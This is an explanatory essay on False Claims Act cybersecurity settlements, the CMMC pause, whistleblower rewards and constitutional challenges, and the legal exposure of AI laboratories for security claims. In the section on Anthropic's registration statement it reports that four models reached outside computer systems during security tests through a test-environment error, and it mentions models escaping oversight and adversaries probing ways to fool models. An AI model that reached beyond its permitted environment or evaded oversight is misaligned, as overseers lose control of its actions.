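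Some companies paid for failures that began under other owners. The Department of Justice's allegations against Raytheon covered 2015 to 2021. In 2024, Raytheon's parent company sold the business concerned, which became part of Nightwing. Nightwing joined the settlement as the successor, although it had not been involved in the conduct. Mayer Brown (2026) advises buyers to check for this kind of liability before acquiring a contractor.

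Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, sold metal parts to defence contractors rather than to the government. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* alleges that the company failed to protect technical drawings of the parts, knew the security requirements also applied to suppliers, and caused the submission of false claims.

Illumina's case is closer to Cisco's, because the alleged weakness was in the product. The government alleged that the DNA-sequencing machines Illumina had sold to agencies had software with security vulnerabilities. Honeywell's case was about the company's own networks. A former IT employee claimed that Honeywell relied on a firewall that was "a smokescreen to hide its inadequate security practices", according to National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement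 Priorities*. Honeywell did not admit this.

The allegations against Johnson Controls, whose customers included the Justice Department, were largely about paperwork. Across 25 contracts and subcontracts, the company allegedly lacked adequate security plans and plans for closing gaps. The government also alleged that it had failed to control access to protected information because it did not know enough about its own systems. A contractor could fairly object that an incomplete document is the sort of ordinary breach that the Supreme Court said the FCA was not meant to punish. But if the second allegation is true, the inadequate plans reflected a serious security problem, because a company cannot restrict access to information if it does not know where the information is.

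### Aero Turbine and the price of a confession

The settlements since 2025 also provide more evidence on whether companies gain by reporting their own failures. Aero Turbine, a California defence contractor, and Gallant, the private equity firm that owned it, disclosed theirs to the Air Force in several written statements. Aero Turbine had not implemented some required controls. Both companies had also given files with sensitive defence information to a software company in Egypt whose staff were not authorized to receive them, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

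Hogan Lovells reports that Aero Turbine had "assumed" that the protections it used to comply with export law were enough. Apparently neither company checked them against the list in the contract. The assumption might have been honest, but a company that certifies compliance without reading the requirements may be reckless. The two companies settled, so no court had to decide whether they had been reckless.

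They paid about 1.5 times the government's loss, the same multiple as Verizon. The companies that had not come forward paid more:

- Georgia Tech paid exactly twice the restitution, as did Raytheon, whose figures appear in the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud*.
- Honeywell paid 2.1 times its restitution of $972,628, a figure reported in Mondaq's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*.
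- Illumina paid about 2.3 times its restitution of $4.3 million.

Together with the earlier settlements, this makes the discount for self-reporting look fairly dependable, although only two companies have received it.

### ILC

ILC Dover, best known for spacesuits, and its sister company ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations about their cybersecurity between January 2018 and October 2024. Consultants told ILC in November 2018 that dozens of security controls were missing, and consultants again found dozens missing in September 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). For most of that time, ILC allegedly had no adequate system security plan.

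Without a plan, ILC could not produce a valid score. With one, the missing controls would still have resulted in scores of -59 and 21, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). ILC Astrospace never posted a score during the period, and ILC Dover had not submitted one that followed the Defense Department's method. The government argued that this made ILC ineligible for Defense Department contracts. On that theory, ILC could be liable even if it had not lied on any invoice.

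ILC's defence work came through subcontracts, and the contractors that hired it had to rely on what it told them because they cannot look up another company's score. This weakens an argument ILC might have made, that anyone at the Defense Department could have seen in the database that Astrospace had no score. The missing score would be hard to call material if officials knew about it and paid anyway.

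The government also accused ILC of storing engineering, manufacturing and quality documents with a cloud provider without checking that the provider met federal security standards, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The whistleblower, ILC's former director of security, claimed the company used the standard version of Microsoft's Office 365 for email instead of the more secure version for government work. He said he raised his concerns internally, but the company did nothing about them and then fired him. ILC did not admit liability.

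Half of ILC's $13 million payment was restitution, so ILC paid twice the government's estimated loss of $6.5 million. The payment was large because the estimated loss was large, not because the government punished ILC more severely than others. The estimate was part of a negotiated settlement, so nobody had to prove in court that the missing controls had reduced the value of ILC's work by that amount.

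### Counting the cases

The ILC settlement is the largest FCA settlement that is entirely about cybersecurity, but not the largest that includes a cybersecurity claim. Crowell & Moring call it the largest ever in a public FCA cybersecurity case, and Arnold & Porter make a similar claim. Hill ASC, a Maryland IT company, had agreed to a larger settlement in July 2025, of at least $14.75 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland IT Company Agrees to Pay $14.75M to Resolve Alleged False Claims* (2025). That settlement covered several allegations about Hill's contract with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, and Hogan Lovells attribute only a portion of it to cybersecurity.

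Law firms' counts of the settlements also seem to differ because some include Hill and others don't. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Settles Another Cyber FCA Suit* (2025) counts Raytheon's as the tenth under the Initiative, and the firm later counted ILC's as the seventeenth. The table lists seven settlements between those two, which would make ILC's the eighteenth, but the numbers match if the firm left out Hill. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors* describes the Illumina and Aero Turbine settlements as the fifth and sixth of 2025, which is correct only if Hill is included.

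The $52 million total for fiscal 2025 must also include Hill. The fiscal year began in October 2024, so it covers that month's ASRC and Penn State settlements and the first seven in the table. These nine total about $53 million, but only $38 million without Hill.

Even the larger figure is less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion in FCA settlements and judgments that the Department of Justice reported for that year in *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

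The annual totals also don't reliably show whether contractors are becoming more honest, because they depend mostly on when a few large cases end. The three settlements in the table from fiscal 2026 brought in just under $3 million, and then, within ten days, ILC and Johnson Controls agreed to pay $18 million. Many other cases are still secret. Julie Bracker, the lawyer for the whistleblowers at Penn State and Georgia Tech, said in 2025 that her firm alone had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal.

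### Outside assessors and the pause in CMMC

The Defense Department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 so that it would not have to rely on contractors' self-assessments. It planned to require an outside assessment before a contractor could receive certain awards. An assessor would have had a good chance of noticing that a company reporting a score of 110 lacked most of the controls.

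The Biden administration reviewed the programme in 2021, cut it from five levels to three and allowed more self-assessment, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. Rule-making then took until 2025. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and concentrated on self-assessments. The second was due to begin a year later and would have required outside assessments for many contracts, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*.

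On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended the second phase and announced a 60-day review. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessment from both new and existing contracts. Contractors must still meet NIST SP 800-171 and assess themselves, and the government can still do some assessments itself.

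The department's main reason for the pause was cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates that certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. These are large sums for a company like Swiss Automation, and they may well drive some suppliers away from defence work. The pause removes only part of this burden, because by these estimates a small business that assesses itself still pays about two thirds as much.

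Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment checks a company at only one point in time. A company can indeed pass an assessment and then neglect its network. But a self-assessment has the same weakness, and the company can also score itself wrongly without anyone else noticing. Her objection supports repeated checks more than it supports removing the outside assessor. She also said that CMMC did not address how to protect a manufacturing line, a more specific fault that the department could correct.

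The review was due to end on 11 September, but in late November Crowell & Moring still described the rules as uncertain. While the pause lasts, the government will depend more on employees to report false scores. Contractors remain liable under the FCA for the scores they submit, as Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* points out.

Outside assessors may also face FCA suits. ILC's former director of security sued Gray Analytics, a cybersecurity company that had worked for ILC and was an accredited CMMC assessor. He also sued ILC's former private equity owner and Ingersoll Rand, the industrial company that bought ILC. The Justice Department took over only the claims against ILC, and the parties dropped the rest without a ruling on their merits. An assessor that passed a client it knew should fail could in principle be liable for causing false claims. Contractors choose and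 pay their own assessors, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient that the risk of triple damages would help offset.

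## 2023 to 2026: the challenge to whistleblower suits and the evidence on deterrence

Most of the government's cases over false security claims began with an insider. By Arnold & Porter's count in November 2026, 11 of the 17 settlements under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative began with a whistleblower's suit. Two days later, the Johnson Controls settlement resolved two more whistleblower suits, according to Crowell & Moring, bringing the total to 12 of 18 settlements.

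Of the six settlements without a relator, two followed a company's own report and two followed a breach. The government started the other two itself, including the Health Net case, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*. Without relators, the Justice Department might have had very few cases against companies that had neither reported themselves nor suffered a breach.

Brenna Jenny of the Justice Department said in January 2026 that whistleblowers continued to play a large role in cyber-fraud cases, according to Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms 'Significant Upward Trajectory' in Cybersecurity Enforcement*. Spotting a misrepresentation requires knowing both what the company told the government and what its network was really like, and security staff often know both.

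Whistleblower suits of all kinds have become more common, though not necessarily because more insiders are coming forward. The department received 980 suits in fiscal 2024, nearly 1,300 in fiscal 2025 and more than 780 by just past the middle of fiscal 2026, according to National Law Review. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Potential Path To Dismissal Of Outsiders' Qui Tam Actions* reports that the department attributes much of the growth to data miners, who search public data for signs of fraud. This method works poorly for cybersecurity because no public database shows whether a company has updated its servers.

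### What relators gain and lose

| Case | Relator's job | Share of the settlement | Time from suit to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet | Senior director of cybersecurity | $2.61 million (29%) | 6 years 6 months |
| Raytheon | Director of engineering | $1,512,000 (18%) | 3 years 8 months |
| Georgia Tech | Two members of the cybersecurity team | $201,250 (23%) | 3 years 2 months |
| Honeywell | IT employee | $375,823 (18%) | About 4 years |
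| ILC | Director of security | $2.35 million (18%) | – |

The Raytheon figures come from Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Another False Claims Act Case for Alleged Failures in Implementing NIST SP 800-171*. Markus, who had continued his suit without the government, received the largest percentage and waited the longest.

The smaller awards are modest for people who may have ended their careers at a company. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza shared the Georgia Tech award, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud Litigation*. An equal split would have given each about $100,000 before tax, more than three years after they sued. They had complained of "increasing retaliation" after raising their concerns, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's First Intervention In Cybersecurity FCA Qui Tam Case Signals Continued Cyber Enforcement*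 (2024).

National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act Risk* names Rachel Tenney as the relator. She claimed that Honeywell had forced her out. ILC appears to have settled its former security director's retaliation claims for $180,000, according to Arnold & Porter. That amount may not have been generous for a senior employee, since the law entitles a successful plaintiff to double back pay.

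Other relators receive nothing. Mark Pannek, a former IT compliance official at the food company Archer Daniels Midland, sued it in 2023 and continued after the Justice Department declined to join. He alleged that hundreds of employees and contractors could open a large store of unencrypted data without a documented reason, while the company received over $1 billion in federal grants and contracts. Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed the complaint in 2026, mainly on materiality, and gave Pannek until 23 September to amend it, according to Mondaq's *Access Denied*.

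Harjani wanted facts suggesting that the agencies would have paid differently if they had known about the company's security. An IT official is unlikely to have them, because he sees the network and perhaps the certifications, but not the agency's discussions about whether to pay. Markus could quote a Defense Department official who had relied on Aerojet's letter. Few relators will have similar evidence before they can demand documents, which they usually cannot do until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

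### The argument that relators are unconstitutional

Defendants have also tried to end relators' suits altogether by arguing that they are unconstitutional. *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) encouraged them. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a relator's suit that it had at first declined to join. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented and placed the FCA's whistleblower provisions in a "constitutional Twilight Zone", according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions* (2025). Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett concurred and wrote that the Court should consider the constitutional question in an appropriate case.

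The challenge rests on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the President. That power normally includes enforcing federal law in court. A relator who continues a suit without the government does much of what a government lawyer would do, although no official chose the relator for the job. Relators' supporters reply that the first Congress passed several laws allowing such suits, so the generation that wrote the Constitution evidently saw no conflict.

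A Florida case, *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, tested the argument. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several Medicare insurers in 2019. She alleged that they had made patients look sicker than they were to receive higher payments. The government declined to intervene, and Zafirov continued the suit on her own.

In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the suit and became the first judge to hold the provisions unconstitutional. She relied on the Appointments Clause, under which the President, a court or the head of a department must appoint "Officers of the United States". An officer is someone who exercises significant authority and holds a "continuing position" established by law. Mizelle thought relators met both conditions, because they enforce the law for the government and the FCA sets their powers, duties and pay.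 She wrote that Zafirov had "appointed herself", which the clause does not allow.

Other defendants quickly copied the argument, but the only later court to accept it was Mizelle's own, in another FCA case. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed her decision. It decided only that a relator does not hold a continuing position, and gave three main reasons:

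- A relator's role lasts for a single case, even if the case takes years.
- The role belongs to one person, and nobody but the Attorney General can take it over.
- A relator has no salary and receives one payment, if the case succeeds.

This seems right, because if Markus had held a federal office, it would have ceased to exist the day he settled with Aerojet. The court did not need to decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, had already upheld the provisions, according to Mondaq.

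### What the courts have still to decide

The Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments back to Mizelle. One relies on the Vesting Clause, which gives the executive power to the President, and the other on the Take Care Clause, which requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Under both, Congress cannot give part of the President's job to a private person he does not control, even if that person's role is temporary. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning therefore does not answer either argument.

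The government's best reply is that it does control the suit. For example, Brook Jackson's suit challenged the scientific integrity of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trials, and the government at first left her to continue alone. It later asked the court to dismiss the suit, partly because it conflicted with public health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026, and Judge Willett (2026) wrote that FCA claims "remain the Government's to control".

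But the government's power to seek dismissal also makes relators less independent than they appear. An administration that depends on a supplier, or wants to protect it, can ask a court to dismiss a suit against that supplier. After *Polansky*, a judge should normally agree if the government reasonably argues that the suit's burdens outweigh its benefits, even if the relator has good evidence.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has heard a similar challenge in a case against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson. Two relators had won a judgment of more than $1.6 billion in that case without the government's help. The court referred the case to mediation after oral argument, so the parties may settle before it rules. The issue has also been raised in an appeal to the Fifth Circuit, which upheld the provisions in 2001, but two of that court's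 judges have recently suggested that it reconsider.

Lawyers at the firm Sheppard expected the losing side in *Zafirov* to petition the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*. The ordinary deadline was 30 November 2026, 90 days after the ruling, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, and asking the Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case would push the deadline back further. Four justices must vote to hear a case. Three have shown interest in this question, but they may prefer to wait until the lower courts have addressed all the arguments or disagreed.

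A ruling against relators would not stop the Justice Department from bringing its own cases. In fiscal 2024, relators' suits accounted for 83 percent of the money recovered under the FCA, and 91 percent of that share came from suits in which the government had intervened, according to Mondaq's *Government Contracts Enforcement*. The department could have brought those cases itself if someone had told it about the fraud. Congress could replace the relator's suit with a reward for information, which would avoid the objection that a private person is exercising the President's power. But whistleblowers would then lose the right to continue when the department declined to act, and the case against Aerojet might have ended in June 2018.

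### Do rewards bring out fraud?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010). They identified who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in about 17 percent of the cases, more often than the SEC or the companies' auditors.

Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they could often earn a reward under the FCA, and 14 percent in other industries. Rewards are a plausible explanation, but other differences between industries might also matter. For instance, a billing clerk may recognise a false claim on sight, whereas fraud in a bank's accounts may be visible only to a few executives. The study also covered only discovered frauds, so it could not show what share of all fraud is revealed by employees.

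Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) examined FCA suits more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They used appeals court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers in different parts of the country could expect to receive. People filed more suits where the expected reward rose, and the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if larger rewards had mainly attracted weak cases.

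Whistleblowers also respond to what they stand to lose. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to federal inspectors when state unemployment benefits became more generous. With higher benefits, employees lose less money if they are fired. This suggests that protection can bring out information even without a reward. Employees need that protection. In 82 percent of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given different duties.

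### Does whistleblowing deter the next fraud?

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by Jetson Leder-Luis, examines whether whistleblower suits over Medicare billing deterred fraud. For successful suits against particular kinds of fraud, he compared Medicare's spending on the services involved with an estimate of what it would have spent without the suits, based on spending on similar services they did not affect. He found that suits that settled for about $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion over five years, because providers stopped submitting many of the claims.

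These were successful suits about large and measurable kinds of fraud, so the average suit probably saves much less. Some of the missing claims may have been legitimate, if doctors became afraid to bill for treatment that patients needed. Still, the estimated savings were so much larger than the settlements that whistleblowing could have been worthwhile even if Leder-Luis overestimated the savings several times over.

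Some evidence of deterrence also comes from corporate accounting. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde studied companies whose employees had complained of retaliation after reporting financial misconduct. Compared with similar companies, these became less likely to misreport their accounts. Because the complaints were not random, other events at the same companies, such as a change of management, might explain part of the improvement.

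The findings about rewards and retaliation probably apply to cybersecurity in broad terms, since security engineers also depend on their income. But the rewards in cybersecurity cases are much smaller. Successful relators in the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied received about $47 million on average, 18 times what Markus received. A hospital employee who might win tens of millions may accept risks that an IT employee would not accept for $375,823.

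The estimate of deterrence is much harder to apply to cybersecurity. Leder-Luis could see Medicare's payments fall, but researchers cannot see how many contractors have false security scores or how that number changes after a settlement. The government also saves money as soon as a hospital stops billing for unnecessary treatment, whereas a contractor that corrects its score from 104 to -142 gives the government valuable information but makes the network no safer until somebody fixes it.

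The Defense Department could test for deterrence with records it already has. MORSECORP's settlement became public in March 2025. If it frightened other contractors, an unusual number should have lowered their scores in the following months, especially those with near-perfect scores and no recent outside assessment. Some might have done so for other reasons, such as preparing for CMMC, but a sudden drop in scores just after the announcement would still be better evidence of deterrence than the number of settlements, which could rise because of more fraud or better detection.

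### Rewards and protection for staff at AI laboratories

An employee of an AI laboratory that sells to the government can file a qui tam suit like any other contractor's employee. If the laboratory has deceived investors, the employee can instead report it to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010. If a whistleblower's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The programme also covers fraud by private companies that sell shares.

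The SEC's programme gives whistleblowers less control than the FCA does, because they cannot pursue a case themselves if the SEC declines to act or drops it. A person whose information had led to the SolarWinds case would have received nothing when the SEC dropped it. An eligible whistleblower could have received roughly $210,000 to $630,000 in the R.R. Donnelley case, in which the company paid $2.1 million.

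The protection against retaliation also has a gap. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the 2010 law protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who has only warned a manager, as most people would do first, must rely on other laws. The main federal alternative for investor fraud, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, generally applies to companies with publicly traded securities and their contractors, so it may not protect employees of a private laboratory.

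Separately, SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The rule covers confidentiality agreements, and the SEC can enforce it even if nobody has kept silent. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards.

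Whistleblowers made a similar accusation against OpenAI in a July 2024 letter to the SEC's chair, which the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, from its departure agreements.

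That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's past agreements with departing staff had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. A non-disparagement clause breaks the SEC's rule only if it impedes reports to the agency, so a clause that clearly exempts such reports can be lawful and still keep a former employee from speaking to journalists.

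California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some staff who raise concerns unrelated to investors. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, which includes a ban on certain false statements. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

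SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the security team might qualify, but a sales employee who knows that a contract contains a false assurance probably would not. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 lets an employee sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, but it offers no reward.

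A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a serious danger that the company has not dealt with properly, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and they could not waive these rights in an employment contract. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

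The security provision would fill an important gap by letting staff report a security weakness even if they know of no false statement to a customer or investor. An engineer might discover, for example, that outsiders could copy a laboratory's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But the bill offers no reward either, so the engineer would be paid only if the weakness also turned out to involve fraud on the government or investors. Staff at the leading laboratories may hold shares worth millions of dollars, so even a large award might not cover the cost of losing their jobs.

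## 2025 and 2026: AI laboratories come under these laws

When an AI laboratory exaggerates how well it protects its model weights, the FCA applies if the claim helped to bring in federal money, and securities law applies if it mattered to investors. Since January 2026, California has also banned some false statements by laboratories about the dangers of their models, even if nobody bought anything because of those statements.

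### Federal contracts

In July 2025 the Defense Department made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Laboratories also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for about a dollar. The potential value of federal AI contracts had already risen to about $4.6 billion in fiscal 2023, from $356 million a year earlier, according to Fina and Suzor's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*.

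Fina and Suzor, of the law firm Miller Shah, expect most FCA suits against AI contractors to be about a model's abilities, such as its accuracy. They think these suits will be hard to win because the model may have changed by the time anyone sues, and its maker may not know why it gave a wrong answer. An agency that buys experimental technology may also have accepted that it would make mistakes.

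Most of these difficulties do not apply to security claims. A company can check its own permissions to find out whether one employee can copy a file of weights, and the answer does not depend on how the model reasons.

But the usual security clauses in defence contracts protect the government's information and generally not the laboratory's model. They require a laboratory that holds sensitive government information to follow NIST SP 800-171, like any other contractor. A laboratory could deserve a perfect score of 110 for the network that holds Air Force documents and keep its model's weights on a separate, badly protected network. The main exception might be a model trained on sensitive government data, because someone who stole its weights might be able to extract some of that data.

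A contract may lack even that clause, because the Defense Department often buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements. These are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, so a security clause applies only if the two sides include it. An FCA case about weights would therefore probably need a specific contractual promise, or a false statement that helped the laboratory win the contract.

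The Defense Department would have good reason to care about such a promise, because a hostile government with a copy of the weights could privately test ways to fool the model that American forces were using. An agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters would have less reason to care.

Competition between laboratories also affects materiality. In June 2026 the department announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). Officials who can choose between several models can drop a supplier more easily than they could have dropped Aerojet. If they kept paying a laboratory after learning that it had misdescribed its security, a court might take that as stronger evidence that the misdescription did not matter to them.

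The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That dispute was not about cybersecurity claims, but a laboratory that loses a contract remains liable for false claims it has already made. The government and relators generally have at least six years to sue.

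None of the 18 settlements under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative involved an AI laboratory. There could be cases under seal.

### Triple damages on a one-dollar licence

If a laboratory gives its chatbot away, the FCA does not apply because the laboratory makes no claim for payment. If it charges an agency $1, the FCA applies, but triple damages are only $3 even if the agency received nothing of value. The penalty for a single invoice would add between $14,308 and $28,619.

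The government could argue that it lost more than it paid. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a case about falsely marked tubes for Army radios, the Supreme Court described the loss as the difference in market value between the goods the government received and the goods it had ordered. Suppose a laboratory normally charges $300,000 for the service it sold for $1, and poor security made the service worth $100,000 less. On the *Bornstein* measure, the agency lost $100,000, and the laboratory would owe three times that amount, $300,000, plus the penalty. The laboratory would reply that an agency cannot lose $100,000 on a $1 purchase. Either position is defensible, since the Court was not considering goods sold at a nominal price.

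The larger risk comes from later contracts. Laboratories presumably charge a dollar because they hope agencies will become regular customers. If an agency tries a chatbot, believes a false assurance about the chatbot's security and then signs a $10 million contract, a relator can argue that the laboratory won the second contract by fraud.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 and published a version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Section 11 makes a company liable for material errors in its registration statement, even honest ones, and applies to the version in effect when the shares went on sale. Anthropic marked the October version as incomplete and subject to change, so an investor who wanted to sue over a sentence in it would first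 have to check that the sentence was still in the final version.

Anthropic used more than 90 of its IPO filing's 335 pages to describe risks. SpaceX had used 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Many of Anthropic's warnings are about theft. Hackers, who might work for a foreign government or be company insiders, could get access to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Someone could get a job at Anthropic under a false identity, or pressure an employee to hand over secrets. Anthropic also warned that its safeguards against misuse of its models could be out of date, or that someone might bypass them or accidentally switch them off, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

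These warnings could be misleading only if Anthropic knew that the event they described had already happened, so a later theft would not show that they were false. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data, but it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, which also covers San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, let the case proceed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Judge Engelmayer was more lenient towards SolarWinds, but SolarWinds had not yet worked out what was wrong when it left its warnings unchanged.

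Other passages in Anthropic's document describe things that the company says it has done. These are easier to test:

- It delayed the pretraining of a new model, the first and longest stage of training, to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. The delay lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.
- Four of its models got into outside computer systems during security tests, because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet.
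- It notified everyone affected, and found no evidence that the models had tried to escape human oversight or had worked together.
- It has strict guardrails, and programmes that limit who can use some of its technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

An investor's lawyer could check Anthropic's schedules to confirm that the delay happened. The stated reason for it is harder to check but matters just as much. If a laboratory delayed training because it was short of chips but told investors the reason was security improvements, its statement would be misleading even though the delay was real. There is no sign that Anthropic did this.

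Anthropic told investors that it was strengthening its protection, which suggests that it did not consider the existing protection good enough for the new model. It did not promise that the improved protection would be good enough. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Anthropic also warned that it might stop work again if its security fell behind what its models could do. An investor who read these passages together would have had a fairly candid account, and would have found it hard to claim later that Anthropic had called its weights safe.

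The word "strict" in the last item is close to puffery. That a programme restricts access is a factual claim, and Anthropic could be liable if no such programme existed.

### After the listing

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about a delay to the company's next model. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). This may be the delay that Anthropic disclosed in October or an extension of it. Amodei wrote that no specific incident had caused the delay, and that he might delay the model further if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

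Rule 10b-5 applies to the essay, but an investor suing under it would have to prove scienter. Section 11 does not apply, because the essay was not part of the registration statement.

The promise to delay again if necessary has extra protection. Since 1995, federal law has shielded many of a public company's statements about the future if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic can make promises about its future security with less legal risk now than it could in its registration statement. The protection does not cover the claim that a delay has already happened, or the reason given for it.

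*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose after the news. A lawyer could use the rise as evidence that investors care about the security of model weights. It would be weak evidence on its own, because investors might have been reacting to something unrelated, or to Amodei's other announcement that more than 100 technical employees were moving from work on more powerful models to projects that included making them safer.

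### How much investors could recover

Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and its founders sold another 23 million. Section 11 damages cannot exceed the offering price, so buyers of these shares could recover at most about $81 billion. They would recover that much only if an error in the registration statement made the shares worthless.

Suppose instead that the price falls to $70 because of such an error. An investor who paid $83 can claim $13. An investor who paid $111.50, the price at which trading opened, can also claim only $13, because Section 11 doesn't count anything paid above $83. If everyone who bought in the offering still held their shares, their claims would total about $12.7 billion. If the price never falls below $83, investors can't recover anything under Section 11, and those who overpaid have to use Rule 10b-5. The companies that agreed to buy a further $26 billion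 of shares privately, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also have to use Rule 10b-5, because Section 11 covers only registered shares.

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June at $135 a share, and its price later fell as low as about $108 before recovering. At the low, buyers in the offering had lost about $27 a share, or roughly $15 billion in all. A fall in price creates liability only if the registration statement was wrong about something that caused the fall. An investor who sued over security at xAI would also have to show that xAI's security was important to a company that launches rockets and runs satellites.

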